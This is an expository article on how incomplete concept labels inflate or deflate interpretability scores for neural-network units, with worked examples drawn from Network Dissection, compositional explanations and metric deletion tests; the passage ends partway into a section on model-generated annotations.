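# Missing Negative Labels in Concept Explanations of Neural Networks

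## What a missing label means when explaining a unit

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each number should represent. After training, interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers represent. They often make short claims such as "this neuron responds to dogs" or "this direction represents harmful requests". A claim that one small part of a network represents one named concept is called a concept attribution, and it usually comes with a score for how well the part matches the concept.

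Researchers compute the score by running the network on a set of inputs and comparing where the part is active with where the concept is present. They need to know which inputs contain the concept and which don't, but most datasets record only the first. A photo tagged "dog" almost certainly shows a dog, but an untagged photo may also show one that no annotator looked for. How researchers treat untagged photos can halve a score or raise it to a perfect 1.0, even though the network hasn't changed. An attribution is inflated when its score is higher than complete labels would give, and deflated when it is lower.

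### Units and their scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that yields a single number, its activation, for each input. The simplest unit is one neuron. In a convolutional image network, a unit can be a channel, which is the response of one learned filter across the picture. A unit can also be a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many neurons. Training a simple classifier (a probe) to detect a concept from the activations produces such a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that re-expresses the first network's activations as a few active components out of many, and each component, or feature, is also a unit.

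Oikarinen and colleagues fit 19 published methods for checking an explanation, which look very different from each other, into one framework. The researcher picks a probing dataset, runs every input through the network and records the unit's activation on each in one column. A second column records whether the concept is present, and the score is some function of the two columns. A row can be a whole image, a single pixel or a token (a word or piece of a word). The concept column can come from an existing labeled dataset, paid raters, another model's predictions, or the prompts that a generator used to make the inputs.

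Activations vary continuously, so many scores need a cut-off first. A researcher might call the unit active on the 5 percent of inputs with the highest activations and inactive on the rest. Four scores built on that yes-or-no column come up again and again:

- Precision is the share of inputs activating the unit that contain the concept.
- Recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit.
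- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both activate the unit and contain the concept, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

IoU and F1 always rank explanations in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active only on the dogs and the cat, so "pet" is the right explanation. Four candidate explanations score as follows.

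| Explanation | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

"Pet" has the same precision as the overly broad "animal" and the same recall as the overly narrow "dog". Suppose the annotator marked both dogs as pets but forgot the cat. The table's column for "pet" would then be identical to its column for "dog", and the precision of "pet", the correct explanation, would drop from 1.00 to 0.67. The two columns alone do not show whether a concept is too narrow or is the right concept with a missing label.

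In the original version of the toy case, the precision and recall columns are the other way round. Oikarinen and colleagues use what they call the simulation framing, which treats the unit's activation as the truth and the concept as a prediction of it. The definitions above follow the classification framing, which treats the concept as the truth and the unit as a detector for it. Switching framings exchanges false positives with false negatives, and therefore precision with recall. Oikarinen and colleagues found both conventions among the papers they compared. Confusing the two can mislead readers, because a very common check is to show raters the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the concept is present. Under the simulation framing the result is called "recall", and a reader used to the classification framing would take a high value to mean that the unit detects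 most instances of the concept. The check can't show this because it includes no inputs on which the unit was inactive.

A third name for a score close to recall is "sensitivity". In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 texts that activate a given SAE feature, had a language model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new ones activated the feature. They applied this to features from an SAE with about a million of them, trained on the small language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. To check whether the language model had written poor imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare the failed texts with the originals without knowing which was which. The raters judged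 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real activating examples, compared with 83 percent of the genuine examples in a control group. So a unit can miss much of its concept even when every text that activates it appears to fit. If someone hopes to use a feature as an alarm for harmful requests, these misses are the dangerous errors, because the requests would go undetected.

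### Present, absent, or never checked

Complete labels mark every input as either containing the concept or not. In real datasets, a label can also be missing. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2021) uses 1 for a concept that an annotator marked as present, 0 for one marked as absent, and ∅ where there is no label. An input with a 1 is a labeled positive, and an input with a 0 is a verified negative, meaning that someone checked and did not find the concept. An input with ∅ is unlabeled and may or may not contain the concept.

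Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give medical records as an everyday example of missing negative labels. A record lists the diseases doctors have diagnosed but usually omits the diseases a patient doesn't have. The lack of an entry for diabetes is therefore weak evidence that the patient doesn't have it, since many people with diabetes are undiagnosed.

Verified negatives are scarce because there are too many to collect, and because confirming that something is absent from a picture can be harder than noticing that it is present. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes an image collection with a vocabulary of 19,794 classes, which range from dog breeds to "love" and "birthday". In the 5.7 million training images with any human-checked labels, annotators confirmed an average of 2.4 classes as present and 2.6 as absent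 per image. The chance that anyone has checked a given class in one of these images is therefore about one in 4,000.

Many of the unchecked pairs are harmless because most classes are absent from most images, but the unchecked pairs also include many of the true positives. Kuznetsova and colleagues had two experts search 100 random images for objects from 600 of the classes. The existing labels covered 43 percent of the object classes present, or 59 percent excluding objects that were tiny, mostly hidden or cut off. They cite an estimate of 83 percent for COCO, an older dataset with only 80 categories. *LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) describes COCO as exhaustively annotated apart from annotation errors, but if the 83 percent estimate is right, those errors omit about one label in six.

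Unlabeled inputs also occur when no annotator is involved. Some researchers test an explanation by generating pictures of the concept from prompts and comparing the unit's activations on those pictures with its activations on an ordinary dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the prompts label only the generated pictures. The ordinary pictures serve as negatives, even though some of them contain the concept.

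### Closed world and open world

Database theory has had names for two ways of reading a missing record since the 1970s. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of an airline database that contains every flight and the cities it connects. A clerk who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse on Air Canada flight 103 concludes that the flight does not connect them. The clerk is using the closed-world assumption, under which anything the database does not record as true counts as false. Under the open-world assumption, the answer would be "unknown", because the entry may just never have been added.

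Reiter had good reason to want the closed world, because false statements about a domain generally far outnumber true ones and storing them all may not be feasible. An airline would need an entry for every city that each of its flights does not serve. But Reiter stated explicitly that the shortcut "presumes total knowledge about the domain", which an airline has for its own timetable.

When people assemble a collection from whatever sources are at hand, a missing statement is not evidence enough that the statement is false. In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) use a sample entry for Marie Curie that lists only her Polish citizenship, although she also held Russian and French citizenship. Under the closed-world assumption, which treats missing statements as false, the entry would wrongly imply that she was never French.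 Razniewski and colleagues recommend this assumption for settings such as company personnel files or student enrollment, where a formal process creates every record. They note that most large knowledge bases built from the web use the open-world assumption, which treats missing statements as unknown. They see a problem with that assumption too, because a database that holds only positive statements can then never answer "no" to any question.

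When scoring a unit, a researcher who gives every unlabeled input a 0 in the concept column is making the closed-world assumption. Leaving unlabeled inputs out of the calculation, which is called masking, follows the open-world assumption, under which a missing label can't be taken to mean that the concept is absent.

### Ten thousand inputs with half the labels missing

Suppose a probing dataset has 10,000 inputs, of which 1,000 contain the concept. A unit is active on 1,000 inputs, and 900 of those contain the concept, which leaves 100 false positives and 100 false negatives. Precision and recall are both 900/1,000 = 0.90, so F1 is also 0.90. The number of inputs that are active, positive or both is 1,000 + 1,000 − 900 = 1,100, so IoU is 900/1,100 ≈ 0.82. These scores make the unit a good detector by most standards.

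Now suppose annotators marked only a random 500 of the 1,000 positives. The unit is active on nine tenths of all positives, so it is active on about 450 of the marked ones. The table gives the counts and scores for complete labels and for each way of treating the 9,500 unmarked inputs.

| | Complete labels | Closed world | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, counted as positive | 900 | 450 | 450 |
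| Active, counted as negative | 100 | 550 | 0 |
| Inactive, counted as positive | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Inactive, counted as negative | 8,900 | 8,950 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| IoU | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Under the closed-world assumption, the unit seems to raise 550 false alarms, but 450 of these are correct detections of a concept that nobody marked. Precision falls to 450/1,000 = 0.45, half its true value of 0.90, because only half of the true positives are labeled. The labeling frequency c is the share of true positives that carry the label. If every positive had the same chance c of being labeled, an assumption that Bekker and Davis call "selected completely at random", closed-world precision would on average equal c times true precision. At the 83 percent estimated for COCO, a unit with a true precision of 0.90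 would score 0.75, and at 43 percent it would score 0.39. A researcher comparing units across concepts could easily mistake a difference in annotators' thoroughness for a difference in the units.

IoU drops from 0.82 to 450/1,050 = 0.43 and F1 from 0.90 to 0.60, because both count false alarms. Recall stays at 0.90 because a random half of the positives is a fair sample of them all, but an unrepresentative half could change it. The unit misses 100 of the 1,000 true positives. Measured recall rises to 1.00 if none of those 100 is among the 500 labeled inputs, and falls to 400/500 = 0.80 if all of them are. Inflation seems more likely in practice, since the same instances may be easy for both annotators and networks. For example, the annotator and the unit can both miss a small, blurred dog at the edge of a photo, and measured recall then doesn't count the unit's miss.

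A harder problem is that the closed-world counts are also consistent with complete labels and a poor unit. Suppose only 500 inputs contain the concept and the annotators found every one. The unit is active on 450 of them and on 550 inputs that lack the concept. Every number in the closed-world column is the same as before, but now the precision of 0.45 is correct, and most of the inputs that activate the unit don't contain the concept. Bekker and Davis make the general point that few labels can mean a rare concept or a low labeling frequency, and that without further assumptions we can't tell which from the labels alone. People who disagree about whether the unit is good can therefore both explain the same counts, and resolving the disagreement takes information from outside the columns, such as a fresh look at some of the 550 inputs.

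Masking avoids treating an unmarked dog as a non-dog, but on this dataset it causes a worse problem. Removing the 9,500 unlabeled inputs leaves only the 500 positives, so no false alarm is possible. The unit is active on 450 of them, which gives a precision of 450/450 = 1.00. IoU becomes 450/500, the same as recall, and F1 rises to 0.95.

The precision of 1.00 does not reflect this unit's quality. If a unit activates at random on 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs, about 100 of those contain the concept, so its true precision is about 0.10. About 50 of those 100 carry a label, so its masked precision is 50/50 = 1.00. A unit that is active on every input gets 1.00 on all four scores. Cole and colleagues describe the same problem in training. If a classifier's training loss skips unlabeled inputs and all the labels are positive, the classifier can reach the best possible loss by answering "present"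 every time.

Masking missing labels becomes workable when a dataset includes verified negatives. Gupta and colleagues took this approach in LVIS, a dataset of images with outlined objects from more than 1,000 categories. They wanted to avoid counting correct detections as mistakes, as when a detector reports a deer, the object is a toy deer, and the annotator wrote only "toy". Checking all 164,000 planned images for every category would have taken over 160 million judgments. Instead, they used two sets of images per category, one in which annotators outlined every instance and one in which they confirmed that there were none. Detections of that category on any other image do not affect the detector's score. Kuznetsova and colleagues follow a similar rule for Open Images, where a model is not penalized for predicting a class that nobody verified on that image.

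Even then, the score depends on how the negatives were sampled. In the example with 10,000 inputs, imagine that annotators also check a random 900 of the 9,000 inputs that lack the concept. The unit is active on 100 of the 9,000, so it is active on about 10 of the 900. Masked precision is now 450/460 = 0.98. That is far more informative than a guaranteed 1.00, but it is still too high because the labels cover half of the positives and only a tenth of the negatives. If the annotators had checked half of the negatives, they would have found about 50 false alarms, and precision would have been 450/500 = 0.90, the true value. Weighting each checked negative by ten and each labeled positive by two gives the same answer with fewer checks.

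That repair needs random checks, which large datasets seldom have. In the validation and test images of Open Images, a classifier proposed classes for each picture, and people checked only the proposals with more than 50 percent confidence. Every verified negative is therefore a mistake by a capable classifier, such as labelling a wolf as a dog. A unit prone to the same confusions would do worse on these negatives than on randomly drawn ones, so the bias here can make the unit's score too low.

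Many probing datasets have no verified negatives, and nobody has the budget to add them. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning methods need only labeled positives and unlabeled inputs. They estimate the labeling frequency c or the class prior, which is the share of all inputs that truly contain the concept, and use the estimate to recover scores such as precision. This works only if their assumption about which positives received labels is correct.

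## Deleting labels on purpose: how explanation scores react

A direct way to test how missing labels affect a score is to take labels that seem complete, delete some, and compute the score again. Oikarinen and colleagues did this for 18 metrics to find out which ones give a lower score to a bad explanation, which they imitated by deleting labels. Their results also show how much incomplete annotation changes each metric's score, and the change is large for every metric they recommend.

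### The two tests

The missing labels test starts with a unit and its correct concept. It changes each positive label in the concept column to 0 with probability one half and leaves the activations unchanged. The new column imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a unit that responds to all pets. The extra labels test keeps every positive label and adds about the same number to random inputs that lack the concept. This imitates an explanation that is too broad, such as "animal" for the same unit.

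Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and counted the units whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passes if this happens for over 90 percent of units in both tests, regardless of how far the scores fall beyond that threshold.

The tests covered eight settings, spanning output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, detectors for bird attributes such as wing color, and the output neurons of two GPT-2 language models. They also included simulated perfect units, which are active on exactly the inputs that contain the concept, for concepts that appear in anywhere from about one input in two to one in 10,000. A metric had to pass on both the real and the simulated units.

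For an output neuron, the correct concept is the class or token it was trained to predict. Nobody knows the correct concept for a hidden neuron, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the class label with the highest IoU. This is slightly circular when IoU is the metric being tested, but the output neurons don't have this problem.

The table gives the share of real units whose score fell, averaged over the eight settings. Precision and recall follow the definitions used so far, so they are swapped relative to the original. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the unit and the label agree. AUC is the chance that a random positive ranks above a random negative, with ties counting half. The table includes two versions of AUC. One treats the concept labels as the truth and ranks inputs by activation, and the other treats the unit as the truth and ranks inputs by label. AUPRC, the area under a precision-recall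 curve, also treats the unit as the truth here.

| Metric | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (Pearson) | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |
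| AUC, unit as truth | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| AUC, concept as truth | 52.8% | 100.0% | fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |

Only the first five scores pass. Precision can't fall when labels are added, because every input that activated the unit and had a label still has one. When labels were deleted, recall fell for a little under half of the units, which is about what we would expect by chance, since random deletion moves recall only slightly up or down.

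The averages obscure one large exception. Among the output neurons of a network trained to recognize places, IoU and F1 fell for only 57 percent of units after deletion. One possible cause is an activation cut-off that leaves a unit active on very few inputs. Suppose a concept has 1,000 labeled inputs and the unit is active on ten of them and nowhere else. IoU is 10/1,000 = 0.0100. Deleting half the labels lowers it to 5/505 = 0.0099, a fall far below the threshold. IoU reacts strongly to missing labels only if the unit is active on a fair share of the concept's inputs.

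Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests is a minimum requirement. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched human-annotated attributes to the best-fitting SAE features, and the F1 of the matches rose steadily with the number of features even when the SAE was untrained. This is a reason for caution about F1, because with enough random candidates, one will fit the labels by accident.

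Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics without changing labels. They scored many units against many concepts and measured how consistently the correct pairs outranked the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation averaged 0.88, cosine 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU 0.81. Recall averaged 0.80, although it fails the missing labels test. When they added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons, cosine's result on those neurons dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while every other metric stayed the same. Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each column's mean, so a constant shift doesn't affect it. They recommend correlation over cosine for this reason.

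### A perfect unit with a share c of its labels

The effect of deletion is easy to calculate for a perfect unit, which activates exactly when the concept is present. Let g be the share of inputs that contain the concept. If a random share c of these inputs keep their labels, then a share cg of all inputs is both active and labeled, and no inactive input is labeled.

Precision is cg/g = c, since cg of the g active inputs are still labeled. Every labeled input activates the unit, so recall stays at 1 and the union of active and labeled inputs is just the g active inputs. IoU is therefore also cg/g = c. F1 is 2 × c × 1/(c + 1) = 2c/(1 + c).

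The covariance of the two columns is cg − g × cg = cg(1 − g), and their variances are g(1 − g) and cg(1 − cg). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives a correlation of √(c(1 − g)/(1 − cg)). The cosine similarity is √c.

The precision-recall curve starts with the labeled inputs. These are all active and make up a share c of the active inputs, so precision is 1 up to recall c. Reaching the remaining 1 − c requires including every input, which lowers precision to g, the share of all inputs that are active. AUPRC is therefore c + (1 − c)g.

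Each of these scores is 1 when the labels are complete. The table shows the scores at c = 0.5 for a fairly common concept and a rare one.

| Metric | Formula | g = 0.1 | g = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | c | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IoU | c | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 2c/(1 + c) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cosine | √c | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correlation | √(c(1 − g)/(1 − cg)) | 0.69 | 0.71 |
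| AUPRC | c + (1 − c)g | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 − (1 − c)g | 0.95 | 0.9995 |
| AUC, concept as truth | 1 − (1 − c)g/(2(1 − cg)) | 0.97 | 0.9997 |

Correlation is close to √c for rare concepts and lower for common ones, falling to 0.58 at g = 0.5. Missing labels therefore lower a perfect unit's score by quite different amounts under the metrics that pass. The Open Images labels covered 43 percent of object classes. At that coverage, a perfect unit for a rare concept would get an IoU of 0.43, an F1 of 0.60 and a correlation of about 0.66. With a threshold of, say, 0.6 for a "good" explanation, this unit would fail on IoU but pass on correlation.

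### Rare concepts

Accuracy and both versions of AUC fail because they give too much weight to inputs where the unit is inactive and the concept is unlabeled. If a concept occurs in one input out of 1,000, deleting half its labels changes the label of one input in 2,000, so accuracy changes by 0.0005, which is under the threshold. A concept that never occurs would still match the unit on 99.9 percent of inputs.

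AUC dilutes the change in a similar way. When the concept is the ground truth, the active inputs that lost their labels join a large pool of negatives, so few of AUC's comparisons involve them. When the unit is the ground truth, AUC dilutes the effect of the extra labels instead. These land on about one in 1,000 of the inactive inputs, and AUC fell by only 0.0008 in the simulations. Both versions of AUC pass both tests on concepts present in at least a tenth of inputs. But an ImageNet class is positive on only 0.1 percent of images, and SAE training encourages features to activate rarely.

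AUC is also hard to estimate for rare concepts. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) derives bounds on how far a score computed from a sample can be from its true value. The bound for AUC with the concept as truth is 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)) times the bound for accuracy, where ρ is the share of inputs that are positive. With 10,000 inputs and 95 percent confidence, the formulas give ±0.014 for accuracy and ±0.43 for AUC at ρ = 0.001. These are guarantees, so the typical error is probably much smaller. Accuracy converged fastest in the paper's simulations, but that is little reason to use it when its value barely depends on the explanation.

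### Samples that favor the strongest activations

Correlation passes both tests when the sample is the whole dataset or a random part of it. Some evaluations of language-model explanations reduce labeling by using top-and-random sampling, which takes half the inputs from the strongest activations and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this method with 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent and 25 random ones. When they doubled the labels, correlation fell for only 60 percent of real units.

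When a concept is rare, the sample usually contains no evidence against an explanation that is far too broad. For a perfect unit, doubling the labels puts a false label on a share g of all inputs. The strongest activations already have labels, so nearly all false labels in the sample are among the 25 random inputs. The chance that these include at least one is 1 − (1 − g)^25, which is 93 percent at g = 0.1, 22 percent at g = 0.01 and 2.5 percent at g = 0.001. In the simulations, correlation fell in 92.8, 22.6 and 2.7 percent of trials. For rare concepts, correlation therefore resembles precision, which ignores inactive inputs altogether.

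Oversampling strong activations does no harm if the calculation corrects for it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) mostly showed raters the images likely to affect the correlation, then weighted each image to offset its higher chance of selection. With a thirtieth of the labels, they reached about the same error as uniform sampling.

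Their raters also made mistakes, on about 13 percent of judgments. An ImageNet class appears in about 50 of the 50,000 validation images. If one rater checked each image, and raters made mistakes at the same rate whether or not the class was present, they would mark some 6,500 images that lack the class and only about 44 that contain it. A researcher who fills in missing labels by asking people about every image could therefore add many more wrong labels than were missing. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues reduced this problem by combining several ratings of each image with a vision-language model's estimate of whether the concept was there.

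### Too narrow, or incompletely labeled?

A metric passes the missing labels test if its score falls when labels are removed. This is the right behavior if the remaining labels describe a narrower concept, but the right concept with missing labels can produce the same label column, as with the forgotten cat in the toy example. For a unit that is active on exactly 1,000 pets, 500 of which are dogs, "dog" with complete labels and "pet" with half its labels missing both get an IoU of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67.

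Oikarinen and colleagues defend the first reading in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a version of the test that uses real categories. For 400 broad classes, they replaced the random half with the largest subclass in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Correlation fell for every unit either way, while IoU fell for 97 percent with random halves and 92 percent with subclasses. So random deletion is a good model of a narrow explanation. But it also models annotators who miss positives at random, and the test doesn't favor either reading.

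The test treats the original labels as complete, which is doubtful for some of the datasets. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is positive on 0.1 percent of images, which works out to one label per image, so a photo of a dog with a tennis ball is labeled for only one of the two. Deleting half of such labels still lowers the score, but the starting score may already have been too low.

Incomplete labels can also make a wrong explanation score higher than the correct one. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 pets are dogs, annotators labeled all the dogs, and only half the pets have the label "pet". IoU is 0.60 for "dog" and 0.50 for "pet", and F1, cosine and correlation also rank "dog" higher. In general, for a perfect unit, a fully labeled subclass scores higher than the correct concept on these metrics whenever its share of the concept exceeds c. An overly broad explanation can also score higher. If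 annotators labeled every animal and 60 percent of the animals are pets, "animal" gets an IoU of 0.60 too.

In the extreme case, the concept has no labels. *FaCT* (2025) describes units in image models that respond consistently to grass or to helmets, which the human annotations did not cover. An IoU score based on those annotations would wrongly mark such units as inconsistent. A perfect grass detector gets an IoU of 0 when c = 0 in the formula above.

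Recall and AUC with the concept as truth fail the missing labels test because they hardly change when annotators miss positives at random. This makes them robust to incomplete labels, but they also hardly penalize an explanation that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off for evaluations that compare generated images with an ordinary dataset, where they call labels taken from the prompts "inherently incomplete". Most of these evaluations use AUC with the concept as truth or the mean activation difference. In an appendix, they call that choice "desirable" because the missing labels then don't affect the score, but they also warn against relying on these metrics alone. For example, if a unit responds to pets in general, the explanation "dog" would score very well on generated dog images even though it is too narrow.

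*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) still scores neuron labels by the mean activation on generated images and by how well activations separate those images from random ones. It also reports a correlation between activations and graded concept scores, so its evaluation doesn't depend on the generated images alone.

As one remedy, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring the precision and recall in F1 from different sources. Raters judge whether the concept is present in inputs that activate the unit, which gives precision without any old labels. Generated images of the concept give recall. For the unit that is active on 1,000 pets, half of them dogs, "pet" now gets a precision, recall and F1 of 1.00. "Dog" gets a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67.

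Rater errors matter much less here because the concept is common among the inputs raters see. If 13 percent of their judgments were wrong, precision would be about 0.87 for "pet" and 0.50 for "dog", which is still a large enough difference to choose correctly between them. The recall figure is less certain because it assumes that a unit responds to generated pets as it does to real ones.

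## Image neurons scored against object annotations

Deletion tests start from complete or nearly complete labels, but Broden, one of the main datasets for explaining image neurons, has missing labels from the start because it combines five datasets made for different purposes. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built Broden for *Network Dissection* so they could compare each channel of an image network with every kind of visual concept, from colors to whole scenes. It has 1,197 concepts.

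| Kind of concept | Source of labels | Average images per concept | Number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Software | 59,250 | 11 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | 32 |
| Part | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | 234 |
| Object | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | 584 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | 47 |
| Scene | ADE | 38 | 468 |

The concept counts add up to more than 1,197, probably because some words name more than one kind of concept. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and most other labels apply to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the work, explains that every pixel automatically received one of eleven common color names. Only the color labels are this complete. An image's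 other labels depend on the dataset it came from, so if a photo from the texture dataset shows a dog, Broden has no record of the dog.

### Which images count

Bau and colleagues scored units by pixel-level IoU. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5 percent of locations in the dataset. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image and called the unit active wherever the map was above that level. They computed a single IoU from the pixels of many images. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04, and the concept with the highest IoU became its label.

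The activation cut-off limits how high IoU can go, so a threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds. Every unit is active on about 0.5 percent of pixels, whatever it responds to. If a concept covers 5 percent of pixels, a unit active only on that concept overlaps with a tenth of it, so its IoU can't exceed 0.10. If a concept covers 0.03 percent, the unit must also be active on other things, and its IoU can't exceed 0.03/0.5 = 0.06. If annotators marked only half of that rare concept, the maximum drops to 0.03, which is below the threshold, so no unit could count as a detector for it.

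Bau and colleagues allowed for the different sources by masking whole images. They scored each concept only on images with at least one label of the same kind. The texture photo with the unrecorded dog has no object labels, so it does not affect the score for "dog". In the remaining images, they made the closed-world assumption and counted every pixel without the concept's label as a negative.

The rule can count an image even if its annotators did not have the concept on their list. Suppose "chandelier" is on ADE's list but not on Pascal-Context's, and a unit is active on exactly the chandeliers. They cover 600 pixels in ADE images, 400 in Pascal-Context images and 200 in texture images. Counting every image would give an IoU of 600/1,200 = 0.50. The rule leaves out the texture images, which raises the score to 600/1,000 = 0.60. But the Pascal-Context images still count because they have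 labels for other objects, so their 400 chandelier pixels are treated as false positives. Leaving out those images too would give the correct score of 1.00. LVIS avoids this problem because each category has its own set of images that count.

The error can also let a broader label outscore the correct one, as with "animal" and "pet" earlier. Suppose both lists include "lamp", and annotators marked 1,500 lamp pixels in the two sources, including all 1,000 chandelier pixels. "Lamp" then gets an IoU of 1,000/1,500 = 0.67 and scores higher than "chandelier", although the unit does not respond to any other lamp.

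A concept missing from the list of candidates can't be chosen as a unit's label. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching such a concept "will not score well for interpretability". Their test with human raters gives a rough idea of how often this matters. For units where raters had agreed with a description written by a person, they asked whether the Broden label described the unit's most active image regions. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognize places, raters accepted 71 percent of the Broden labels, while a second group accepted 91 percent of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. Bau and colleagues attribute the first-layer result to Broden's limited choice of colors and textures.

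### How NOT turns a missing label into evidence

Many units don't fit any single concept. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described them with formulas that join Broden's concepts by AND, OR and NOT. There are far too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search, which starts with single concepts and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It extends each of these by one concept in every allowed way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

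They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognize places, using ADE images and 1,105 concepts. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some of the rise is automatic, since a search over formulas of up to ten concepts includes the single-concept ones. But the longer formulas also corrected some misleading labels. One unit's single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula included pitches, courts and stadiums, excluded football fields and railings, and had an IoU of 0.17.

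Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 88 described a meaningful combination. In 28 of these, the images were related even though the words had no obvious connection. For example, a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seemed to detect vertical rails, which have no label in Broden. Another ten had the form "this AND NOT that", such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

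The method computes NOT by swapping the 0s and 1s in a concept's column. A pixel without the label "blue" has a 0 for "blue" and therefore a 1 for "NOT blue". If the pixel is blue but the label is missing, the error supports an explanation that includes "NOT blue".

In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 water pixels are blue, but only 100 of those 600 have the label "blue". Broden's color labels don't have this gap, because software labels the color of every pixel, but the same arithmetic applies to objects that annotators overlooked. The table gives the IoU of three explanations for two units. The first unit is active on all 1,000 pixels, and the second is active only on the 900 without the label "blue".

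| Explanation | Active on all 1,000: complete labels | Active on all 1,000: 100 marked blue | Active on 900: complete labels | Active on 900: 100 marked blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| water AND blue | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| water AND NOT blue | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

For the unit that is active on all the water, missing labels raise the score of "water AND NOT blue" from 0.40 to 0.90. If b is the share of the water that is blue and c is the labeling frequency, the score is 1 − bc, compared with 1 − b for complete labels, so it rises as the labeling frequency falls. The score of a positive concept falls instead, as the deletion tests showed.

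The inflated score does no harm here if the search also includes "water", which still scores 1.00. The other unit is more worrying because it is active on 500 of the 600 blue pixels, so "NOT blue" is a bad description. With complete labels, "water" scores highest by a wide margin, but with the missing labels, "water AND NOT blue" gets a perfect score and is chosen instead. This error only requires that the marked instances differ from the unmarked ones in some way that also affects the unit. For example, annotators might mark only bright swimming pools as blue, while the unit responds to lakes and rivers.

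NOT terms often add very little to the scores of the published formulas. One unit's formula began with "balcony interior" and scored 0.088 with three concepts. Excluding doors, curtains and armchairs raised the score to 0.089. If the unit is also active on a few unlabeled doors, complete labels could erase that gain. A reader may take "NOT door" for a finding about the network, although the three exclusions together raised the score by only 0.001.

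Mu and Andreas also explained units in a language model, where NOT is much safer. The model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and most of the concepts were simple facts, such as whether the second sentence contains "nobody". Software can check this for every sentence, so a missing label means the word is absent. The part-of-speech labels are less certain because they come from an automatic tagger, but the tagger still checks every pair of sentences.

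### Replacing the annotators with a model

People can't outline every concept in every image, but a segmentation model can estimate the outlines. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used CAT-Seg, which takes any written list of concepts and assigns one to each pixel. They then searched for formulas with up to three concepts, using much the same method as Mu and Andreas.

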